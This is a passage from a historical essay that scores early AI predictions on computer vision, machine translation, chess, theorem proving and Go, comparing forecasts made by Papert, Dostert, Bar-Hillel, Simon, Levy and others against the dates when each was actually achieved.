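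Minsky and Papert had also been pessimistic about a distant precursor of this method, a machine in which one layer of simple threshold units feeds another. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), they admitted that almost nothing was known about what such a machine could compute, but they believed it could do little more than the much simpler machines whose limits they had already proved. This claim of difficulty was wrong, although nobody in 1971 had a good way to train such a machine, or a computer fast enough to make the training worthwhile.

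### Scoring the goals

Papert gave the group 24 days to meet his July target and 55 days to meet his August targets. The table lists separate scores for the July and August targets, under a lenient and a strict criterion.

| Goal | Lenient criterion and delay ratio | Strict criterion and delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple blocks (July) | Bricks only, in clear light, by the end of 1966: 7 or less | Balls, bricks and cylinders in one M.I.T. system, which it still lacked in June 1973: above 100 |
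| Cluttered scenes (August) | Plain blocks that overlap, 1970: about 30 | Patterned objects against patterned backgrounds, 2017: about 340 |
| Naming everyday objects (August) | Usually the right name among five guesses, 2012: about 310 | Reliable names from unusual angles and in unusual places, which programs still lacked in 2019: above 350 |

Several of these dates are open to dispute. The lenient score for blocks depends on Minsky and Papert's own statement in 1973 that in 1965–66 the group had developed programs for building towers, using clearly lit blocks that did not overlap. Counting only the public demonstration of spring 1968 gives a ratio of about 27. For cluttered scenes, 2017 is the year of Mask R-CNN, a network from Facebook's researchers that names and outlines each object in everyday photographs, though its outlines were far from perfect.

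By a strict standard, computers learned to name objects later than many histories would say. In 2015 a Microsoft network had an error rate of 3.6% on ImageNet, below the 5.1% of a person who had practised on the same test. But in 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects at odd angles and in odd places, and found that the accuracy of leading programs fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. This seems the fairer test, because Papert's cups would have been lying around a laboratory however somebody had left them.

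The ratio of 310 makes this look like the worst forecast in the history of AI mainly because the claimed time was so short. Simon's chess forecast missed by 30 years but has a ratio of 4. Papert's group missed by 46 years on the lenient criterion for naming objects, and if Papert had allowed ten years, the same outcome would have given a ratio of 4.6. With a claim of two months, finishing after one year, a delay any researcher would regard as normal, already gives a ratio above 6.

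Papert was also assigning summer work, and people often set targets for such work that they only half expect to be met. He gave no probability that the group would get as far as cups. The delay in years is therefore more informative here than the ratio, and taking the median across many claims would keep this one from dominating. The evidence of overoptimism is still strong because, unlike the Dartmouth plan, this project had a team that kept working on the problem for years.

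### Vision in 2025 and 2026

The littered desk in the 1970 proposal is no longer a hard case. Given a photograph of one, a general-purpose AI model will usually name the books, pens and telephone correctly, and often read the titles on the spines. Separating figure from ground has also become routine. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever object the user clicks on, including kinds it has no name for. Meta trained it on more than a billion outlines in 11 million pictures.

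The surprising failures have been on tasks that people find trivial. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models questions such as whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The models' accuracy averaged about 58%. In 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or a logo with an extra stripe, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. Accuracy averaged 17%, and most wrong answers were the usual number. On ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar published in September 2025, people read 89% of the clock faces correctly, while the best of eleven models read 13% correctly.

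Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the scores don't show how well the best systems of late 2026 can read a clock. They do show that progress was uneven, in the pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Models could solve competition mathematics before they could reliably count an animal's legs. The counting errors have almost the opposite cause to the errors at M.I.T. in 1970. Winston's robot had to work out every object from its edges, with almost no information about the world beyond blocks. The models of 2025 had learned so much about what animals usually look like that they often gave the usual number of legs instead of the number in the picture.

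## Machine translation: a promise of five years and a proof that it could not be done

In January 1954 a linguist told reporters that machines might be translating important kinds of text within five years. In 1960 a philosopher, probably the first person to work mainly on machine translation, published what he considered nearly a proof that no machine would ever translate as well as a qualified person. Both claims are specific enough to check.

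### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations within seconds. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute and had designed the simultaneous interpretation system for the Nuremberg trials, arranged the demonstration with IBM. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and come back convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

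The system had 250 dictionary entries and six rules. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, worked out the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The computer translated more than 60 prepared sentences. Most were about organic chemistry, but reporters preferred to quote the 20 or so on other subjects, such as one defining the size of an angle by the ratio of arc length to radius.

Garvin split many Russian words into a stem and an ending, and gave each entry at most two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code number selected a rule, and the other two were markers that the rules could check for in neighbouring entries. The program processed the sentence about the angle as follows.

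| Russian entry | English choices | What the program did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied the only choice | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Code 121: checked the next entry, found marker 222, took the second choice | angle |
| -a | of / nothing | Code 131: looked back for marker 23, did not find it, took the first choice and put it before the stem | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied the only choice | is determined |
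| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Code 151: looked ahead for marker 25, found it in the next word, took the second choice | the relation |
| -yem | by / nothing | Code 131: no marker 23, so the same steps as for -a | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of / nothing | Copied the stem, then the same steps as for -a | of length |
| dug-, -i | arc; of / nothing | Copied the stem, then the same steps as for -a | of arc |
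| k | to / for | Code 121: checked the next entry, found marker 221, took the first choice | to |
| radyius- | radius | Copied the only choice | radius |
| -u | to / nothing | Code 131: looked back, found marker 23 on k, took the second choice | (nothing) |

Without the last step, the machine would have printed "to to radius", because the preposition and the case ending can both be translated as "to". The choice between "coal" and "angle" impressed the newspapers, but it is easier than it looks because the ending always shows which word is meant. *Ugla* means "of angle" and *uglya* means "of coal".

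Garvin had avoided the harder problems. He stored verb forms such as "is determined" whole, so the program never had to analyse a verb. The sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins concludes that the program translated the chemistry sentences by rule, and that with a larger dictionary it could have handled others built on the same patterns. Garvin had written entries and codes specifically for the remaining sentences.

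### Dostert's forecast

*Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, records Dostert's warning that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he said that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

According to the *New York Herald Tribune*, 100 rules would be enough to govern 20,000 words. Hutchins does not know whether Dostert said this, but *Electronic Translation* attributes to him a similar estimate of as many as 100 rules for scientific and technical literature in general.

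Dostert's estimate assumed that each rule would cover 200 words. In the demonstration, six rules had covered 250 entries, or about 42 per rule, so each rule would have to cover almost five times as many words once the vocabulary grew. The demonstration could not show that this would happen, because Garvin had chosen the sentences and the rules together. In practice, larger vocabularies made the rules less useful. When Georgetown received its first large grant in 1956 (officially from the National Science Foundation, though the money came from the CIA), the new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them.

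The *Herald Tribune* also reported that a machine would eventually translate the sentence "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework." This is much harder than the coal and angle example because no word ending shows which kind of apron is meant, and "plane" suggests an airport while "housework" suggests a garment.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, began working on machine translation at M.I.T. in 1951. In late 1958 he visited almost all the main American research groups. He estimated that annual spending on the subject worldwide had by then grown to about $3 million, from little more than $10,000 in 1952. In his survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that early success with the easiest problems had persuaded many researchers that they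 would soon have a working system.

His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes. In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." The argument runs as follows:

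1. To translate the sentence well, a machine must work out whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children.
2. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.
3. The passage does not give these sizes, so the machine would need knowledge of the world as well as a dictionary. Since other sentences depend on other facts, it would need a universal encyclopedia.
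4. The facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine infer them as people do.
5. So no "existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen" here, and high-quality translation needs a human editor.

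Bar-Hillel was arguing against a popular idea from a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver sent to some 200 acquaintances in July 1949. The memorandum had started much of the research. In it, Weaver suggested that a reader can always tell what an ambiguous word means by seeing enough of the words on either side, so the practical problem is to find out how many words are enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who use what they already know. A machine without that knowledge could store the whole book and still be unable to determine which meaning of "pen" was intended.

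He gave an example against one version of Weaver's idea, in which a program picks the meaning that best fits the subject of the nearby words. In "The pen was in the inkstand", such a program would correctly take "pen" to mean the writing tool. The nearby words are the same in "The inkstand was in the pen", so the program would choose the writing tool again, although "pen" there means an enclosure.

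Bar-Hillel also thought that his colleagues misjudged how much work remained, an error other researchers had called the "80% fallacy". If the words of a 20-word Russian sentence have two possible translations each on average, the whole sentence has tens of thousands. Suppose a program chooses a translation for 16 of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four. Only 3⁴ = 81 versions of the sentence remain, so the program seems to have done over 99% of the work, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the job to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain beyond "every conceivable effort".

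Much of this argument has held up. Choosing the right meaning of "pen" does take knowledge of the world, and nobody has managed to write down enough of it by hand, despite decades of attempts. The step from infinitely many facts to impossibility is much weaker, because a program can produce every one of the facts about the chairs on demand from the number eight and a rule for comparing numbers. Bar-Hillel could fairly answer that the hard part is knowing which inference to make and when. But he had shown only that nobody had a good proposal in 1960, not that nobody could imagine one.

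Elsewhere in the survey, Bar-Hillel wrote that he did not believe machines would ever consistently translate well unless their programs let them learn. He did not follow up this remark, and he warned his colleagues against expecting much from statistics about language. In the appendix, he ruled out high-quality automatic translation for the foreseeable future, but in the survey he called it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

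### What ALPAC was asked and what it found

In October 1963, three US agencies that had supported translation research for about a decade asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already been sceptical about AI in 1961.

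ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted that agencies could fund machine translation research either as basic science or because it clearly promised early practical benefits. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly paid for it in the hope of practical benefits, and judged it on that basis. It first looked for a shortage of translators and found none. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

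ALPAC based its best-known finding, that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine, on a strict definition of machine translation that required useful output with no human editing. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In a sample from a system at the Euratom laboratory in Italy, an article on space biology listed "maritime piglets" among the experimental animals, because the Russian for guinea pig is literally "sea piglet".

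Adding human editors did not make machine translation much more economical. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for in-house translators and $33 for outside contractors. This counts against Bar-Hillel's other forecast, made in 1960, that commercial centres combining machines with human editors had a serious chance of becoming practical once a few remaining problems were solved, including automatic reading of print.

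The committee made one unfair comparison. It printed a dozen of the 1954 sentences next to the recent samples and observed that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this a major flaw, because the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. The demonstration, which had made translation look too easy, made the researchers look twelve years later as if they had gone backwards.

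The committee's question was also narrow. Hutchins points out that it considered only what the US government needed, which was mostly English translations of Russian scientific and military material. It did not consider businesses, other countries or other languages. A government with plenty of cheap Russian translators could reasonably decide that it did not need a machine, but that decision is little evidence about whether one was possible. The committee thought sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out.

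According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and persuaded many people that the whole field had failed. But he says people exaggerate its direct effect. Georgetown's project had received no money since 1963, and groups at Harvard and two other universities had stopped before the report came out. The University of Texas group carried on until 1975.

By 1971, Bar-Hillel had become more pessimistic about matching a good human translator. He wrote in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* that this ideal "has led to a dead end". But he also admitted that he had used "high quality" in much too absolute a sense, since a translation can be good enough for one reader and useless to another.

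### How well machines translate now

The methods that eventually worked were statistical. Around 1990, researchers at IBM wrote programs that used the bilingual records of Canada's parliament to estimate how likely each English phrase was to match each French one. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and most of the best systems are now large language models. These models translate Bar-Hillel's passage correctly, but that is weak evidence on its own, because textbooks have reprinted his sentence so often that it was almost certainly in the training data, along with the explanation.

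Evaluations on new texts are more informative. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs such an evaluation every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, describes how professional annotators marked errors in translations between 16 pairs of languages. For most pairs, they also gave each passage a score out of 100.

The organisers included a professional human translation for 15 of the language pairs, and it reached the top group in only six. It was alone at the top in five: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese. The best overall system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the human translation in ten.

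Gemini sometimes scored much higher than the human and sometimes much lower. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human 70.5. From English into Icelandic, Gemini scored 77.6 and the human 87.5.

The result is less decisive than it looks. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations had not been edited the way a published book or a sworn translation would be. Annotators may also have had their own preferences in style, and they often disagreed. From English into Chinese, where ten systems ranked above the human, the correlation between annotators' scores was only 0.23. One of the ten pairs, English into Maasai, should hardly count. Gemini scored 9.8 there against the human's 9.6, but Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable.

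Microsoft had announced parity with human translators for Chinese-to-English news in 2018. But Samuel Läubli and colleagues soon found that professional translators preferred the human versions when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences. The 2025 evaluation used whole documents, and the organisers chose difficult ones where they had enough material, so it is a better basis for dating parity.

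*In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the 2026 evaluation, and annotators rated 49% of them as major. But the evaluation cannot serve as a simple rerun of the comparison with professional translators, because the WMT organisers encouraged their translators to start from machine output and planned no human translation at all for many language pairs (WMT, 2026).

An automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave these edited translations the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. This may mean that a person and a machine working together, much as Bar-Hillel recommended, still do better than either alone. It may also mean that the judge gives better ranks to translations that stay close to the structure of the original. Automatic scores deserve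 some suspicion here, because in 2025 they put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in almost every language pair, but human annotators ranked it well below the leaders in many of them.

The remaining weaknesses are mostly outside ordinary prose in widely used languages. In 2025, systems asked for Maasai often produced Swahili, and systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce formal standard Arabic. Speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Specialist vocabulary is also a problem. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models working on English and Turkish scientific texts were still well behind human experts at following expert terminology.

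Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 about a different danger, a smooth translation that is wrong in places without giving the reader any sign of it. Readers in the 1960s could see at once that the translation of the passage about guinea pigs had gone wrong. A fluent modern mistranslation is much harder to notice for anyone who cannot read the original.

### Scoring the two claims

Dostert's forecast has no single fulfilment date, because "important functional areas" could mean many things. The earliest reasonable date is 1963, by which time Georgetown had installed working Russian-to-English systems at Euratom and at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A stricter scorer could choose 1977, when Canada's weather service began using a system called Météo to translate its forecasts into French, with people correcting only a small part of the output.

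| Criterion | Date | Delay ratio for five years | Delay ratio for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working systems for scientific Russian, with poor output | 1963 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Regular use for one narrow kind of text, with little editing | 1977 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Parity with professionals in most language pairs tested | 2025 | 14 | 24 |

It is harsh to score Dostert on parity with professional translators, because he never promised it and said that whole books were not yet possible. Even so, he was too optimistic on every line of the table, and we reach the lenient date of 1963 only by ignoring his words "several languages". His method also failed, since Georgetown dropped the 1954 codes long before it had a working system.

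Parity with human translators is a much fairer test of Bar-Hillel's claims, because he used the average qualified translator as his standard. He gave no date, so we can't calculate a delay ratio for him. He was right that machines would not meet the standard in the foreseeable future, since they took 65 years to do so in most of the languages tested, but he was wrong that they never would.

Dostert and Bar-Hillel made different mistakes. Dostert generalised from sentences that his own team had chosen to suit its rules, so he had almost no evidence about ordinary text. Bar-Hillel understood ordinary text very well and correctly identified the knowledge that machines lacked. But he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine, and in fact a machine could learn enough of it by training on text that people had already written.

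## Chess, Go and mathematical proof

Games and proofs are easier to score than translations, because a game has a winner and mathematicians can check a proof. Herbert Simon made predictions about both in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

### Four predictions for 1967

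Simon predicted that within ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements in words about how such programs behave.

People sometimes quote the fourth prediction incompletely. An extract on the economics blog Conversable Economist stops at "qualitative statements", but *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* gives a fuller quotation, in which these statements had to be about computer programs. The shortened version would already have been true in 1957, when most psychological theories were qualitative statements of some kind.

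Simon based the predictions on a handful of recent programs and on how fast the field was moving. The Logic Theorist could find proofs in logic. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music that a competent judge had described to Simon as aesthetically interesting. He warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

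This was weak evidence that a computer would be world champion by 1967. The chess program that Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon wrote soon afterwards lost to a ten-year-old, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus often pointed out. The evidence on theorems was better, but the Logic Theorist had proved only theorems that people already knew. Newell and Simon listed the program as a co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

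The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that it was irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, answered that they meant the words exactly as people use them about humans.

### Forty years to a chess champion

IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, 39.5 years after the speech, which gives a delay ratio of 4. The match was not for the official title, but Simon's exception for the rules seems to cover that. A stricter scorer might consider a one-point margin too narrow to show which player is stronger, and use the 2006 match instead, in which Deep Fritz, a program running on a personal computer, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. The ratio would then be 4.9.

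Both programs searched a tree of continuations. Such a program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to some depth. There, a formula called the evaluation function gives each position a score. A pawn might count 1 point, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth −5 and +3 to the program, and move B allows two replies, leading to 0 and +1. The program chooses B, because the opponent's best reply to A leads to −5 and the best reply to B leads to 0. If it has examined B first, it can stop examining A as soon as it finds the −5, because A is already worse than B. This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning, the idea McCarthy had at Dartmouth.

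Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a chess program has to examine. A player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, produces 35¹² or about 3 × 10¹⁸ positions. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov. At that speed, examining 35¹² positions would take more than 800 years. If a program always examined the best moves first, pruning would reduce the number to roughly 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, which would take about half a minute. No program orders its moves that well, and Deep Blue also followed some forcing sequences much deeper, but it still looked about 12 moves ahead in a three-minute search.

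Even with perfect pruning, looking one move further multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. Programmers could therefore search deeper by using faster hardware, without any new idea about chess. Each of Deep Blue's 480 special chips could examine at least two million positions a second.

Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess described two kinds of program. One examines every move to a fixed depth, and the other picks out a few promising moves, as people do. Shannon preferred the selective kind and thought the exhaustive kind would be slow and weak. But exhaustive search was easy to program and hard to break, and it improved with every new generation of computers. After it won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned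 selective search.

Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov depended on chess knowledge as well as speed. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Simon and Toshinori Munakata noted that the machine's speed had only doubled since its 1996 defeat, which would have added less than one move of depth. They concluded that most of the improvement came from better knowledge of chess. The account by Campbell and colleagues supports them. After 1996 the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. But both the 1996 and 1997 machines depended on examining tens of millions of positions a second, while Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two a second.

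### Why chess taught so little about thinking

Early researchers hoped that chess would reveal principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Deep Blue's knowledge was about things like rooks on the seventh rank, which is useful only in chess. Its search method is more general, but it works well only where a program can list every option, compute exactly what each one leads to, and score the result with a decent formula, and few problems outside games meet those conditions.

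McCarthy made a more specific complaint in *AI as Sport*, published in Science in 1997, a month after the match. He said that chess programmers had replaced thought with computing power and had given up three things that people do. People consider only a few promising moves. If a move fails in one position, they don't reconsider it in a similar position unless something relevant has changed. They also divide the board into parts and analyse each part separately. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where he thought people would play almost as well as before but existing programs could no longer search deeply enough.

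McCarthy blamed the tournaments, and compared computer chess to genetics if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. Ensmenger largely agrees, and adds that programs with less chess knowledge may even have played better. That is hard to reconcile with the year Deep Blue's team spent adding chess knowledge to the evaluation function, although this knowledge was too specialised to support McCarthy's case for chess as a science.

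Simon had wanted a selective program because he was trying to explain how people think. MATER, which he wrote with George Baylor in the 1960s, found most of the famous checkmating combinations it was tested on while considering no more than 100 possibilities. Gobet recalls in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that the 1997 result pleased Simon because it vindicated his prediction, but also disappointed him because it was achieved by brute force.

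Simon never gave up the predictions. In *Herbert A. Simon*, a June 1994 interview for *Omni* magazine (Stewart, 1994), he said that the other three had come true within the ten years and that chess would take 40 years instead of 10. No computer had yet beaten a champion in a match, so the correction was a new forecast, and it was exactly right. He explained the delay by saying he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. More programmers would no doubt have helped, but in 1967 they could not have had a computer nearly as fast as Deep Blue. In a 1998 email to the philosopher William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

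### Levy's bets

In 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy bet McCarthy and Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. Levy recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that this was more than half a year's salary. He won the bet, and then won another on a five-year extension. He did not lose until 1989, when Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, beat him. If McCarthy and Michie really expected to win, their claim has a ratio of 2.1, about half of Simon's, although their target was a much weaker player.

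Some time after the second bet, Levy published an article on when brute-force programs would beat Kasparov. By his own account, he predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning champion in 1997. Kasparov first became champion in late 1985, so Levy probably made the forecast about a decade ahead. Its ratio is 1.

Levy also got the method right, which makes his forecast more impressive than if he had only guessed the date. He had an advantage over Simon, who had no trend to extend in 1957, because by Levy's time programs had been improving steadily with faster hardware for years. But Levy was wrong about Go, where he expected a program to reach world-champion level in about 2035.

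### What counts as an important new theorem

Simon told Stewart that a computer had proved a significant theorem by 1967, but he did not name it. The best candidate is probably a result about lattices, a type of algebraic structure, that researchers found around 1966 with an interactive program called SAM. It answered an open question, but a person was guiding the program, and few mathematicians would call the result important.

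The four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, is undoubtedly important. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1852. Appel and Haken worked out how to reduce the infinitely many possible maps to fewer than 2,000 arrangements, then used a computer to check them. The computer's work was essential, but people discovered the proof, so it does not fulfil Simon's prediction that a computer would make such a discovery.

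In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of searching. The conjecture says that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements. It had been open since the 1930s, and people had tried and failed to prove it. EQP derived new equations from old ones, using rules to choose which to try, so this result is the closest to the method Simon had in mind. The conjecture was well known among logicians, but little else in mathematics depended on it.

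The 2026 results meet a much higher standard. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for any ε > 0, the answer is at most about *n* to the power 1 + ε when *n* is large. According to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's argument shows that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ such pairs.

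*An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) notes that the mathematician Sawin soon gave an explicit exponent of about 1.014. If we ignore the constant in front, a million points would have only about 1.2 million unit distances, but 10¹⁰⁰ points would have about 26 times as many unit distances as points. This multiple keeps growing with the number of points, at a rate that Erdős had thought impossible. The true maximum is still unknown, since the best known upper limit has an exponent of 4/3.

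In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon called the unit distance problem arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry and its solution an outstanding achievement. Mathematicians simplified and checked the argument only after the model had produced it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that arrived at the same central construction without internet access. Its developers already knew that the conjecture was false, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the original result, but it suggests that the first success was not a fluke.

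In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in analysis, so it is a stricter test than a counterexample to a single famous conjecture.

| What counts as success | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A new result of any size, with a person guiding the program | SAM's result on lattices, about 1966 | About 0.9 |
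| An important theorem, with a computer checking the cases | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 1.9 |
| A computer finds the proof of a conjecture that specialists know well | Robbins conjecture, October 1996 | 3.9 |
| A computer settles one of the main open problems of a field | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | 6.9 |
| A computer proves a conjecture that settles other major problems | Local smoothing conjecture, October 2026 | 6.9 |

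Simon was right about the timing only if "important" means almost nothing. On a generous reading of the word, the Robbins conjecture is probably the fairest choice, and it gives almost the same ratio as chess. On a stricter reading, the prediction did not come true until 2026, and Simon also loses credit on method, because the models that succeeded were neural networks that had learned from data.

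### Music and psychology

Simon defended the music prediction with his own experiment. He played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without telling them what the music was, and they found it aesthetically interesting. In the interview with Stewart, he denied that this test was subjective. But it was easier than the test in his speech, which required critics to accept that the music had considerable aesthetic value. He also reported in the speech that a competent judge already found ILLIAC's music interesting, so the prediction had met his later standard before he made it.

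The psychology prediction has a similar problem, because nobody agreed on how to count theories. Simon admitted to Stewart that people could quibble about the word "most", but pointed out that many psychologists had accepted his and Newell's General Problem Solver, a program that works by reducing the difference between its current state and a goal state. Gigerenzer and Goldstein judge that the prediction failed. They found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, one of the places most likely to adopt the new approach, ran no simulations of thinking even in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely adopted the idea of the mind as a computer only after they got personal computers in the late 1970s, and even then they did not write most of their theories as programs.

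### Go: a hundred years, or ten

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Go would be far harder for computers than chess. Go players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a keen Go player, said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans. He also said that a reasonably intelligent person who took up the game could beat every existing program after a few months.

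Hut had good reasons to be pessimistic. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess. The newspaper calculated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead in Go, even with pruning.

Faster hardware would eventually have reduced that time, but programmers also had no good way to score the positions at the end of the search. Counting captured territory doesn't work, because one stone can turn a large, secure-looking structure into a loss. Experts can sense whether a group of stones can survive, but they struggle to explain how they know. David Fotland's program, one of the strongest of the time, had about 1,100 hand-written patterns and 200 strategic concepts, but still played badly.

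Levy gave the same reason for his forecast of 2035. He asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract expert players' knowledge. Bar-Hillel had made the same assumption about translation.

By 2014 programs were much better, but professionals still gave them a head start of four stones. *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs, when a machine would win without a head start. He answered "maybe ten years" and said that he did not like making predictions (*The Mystery of Go*, 2014). Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years. They had an interest in making the problem sound hard, since their company, Google DeepMind, had just solved much of it, but Coulom's answer suggests they were not exaggerating.

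DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, 4–1. That was 18.6 years after Hut's forecast and 1.8 years after the article that quoted Coulom, so Hut's ratio is 0.19 and Coulom's is 0.18. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date of superhuman play. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year. This did not prove that it was better overall, but in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If October 2017 is the date, Hut's ratio is 0.20 and Coulom's is 0.34.

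With the 2016 date, the two ratios are almost equal, but Hut was wrong by at least 81 years and Coulom by about eight. Even an eight-year error would matter to anyone planning research around the forecast. Levy's ratio depends heavily on when he made his forecast. If he first named 2035 in 1994, the ratio is about 0.5. If he made the claim in early 2015, it is about 0.05, because he expected a 20-year wait and the actual wait was one year.

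In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave an estimate similar to Coulom's. The ratio for a ten-year forecast made then is about 0.9, so he got the date nearly right. But he expected the winning program to use alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue had, and doubted that the main rival method, Monte Carlo search, which AlphaGo used, would play a significant part.

### How learned judgement removed the obstacle

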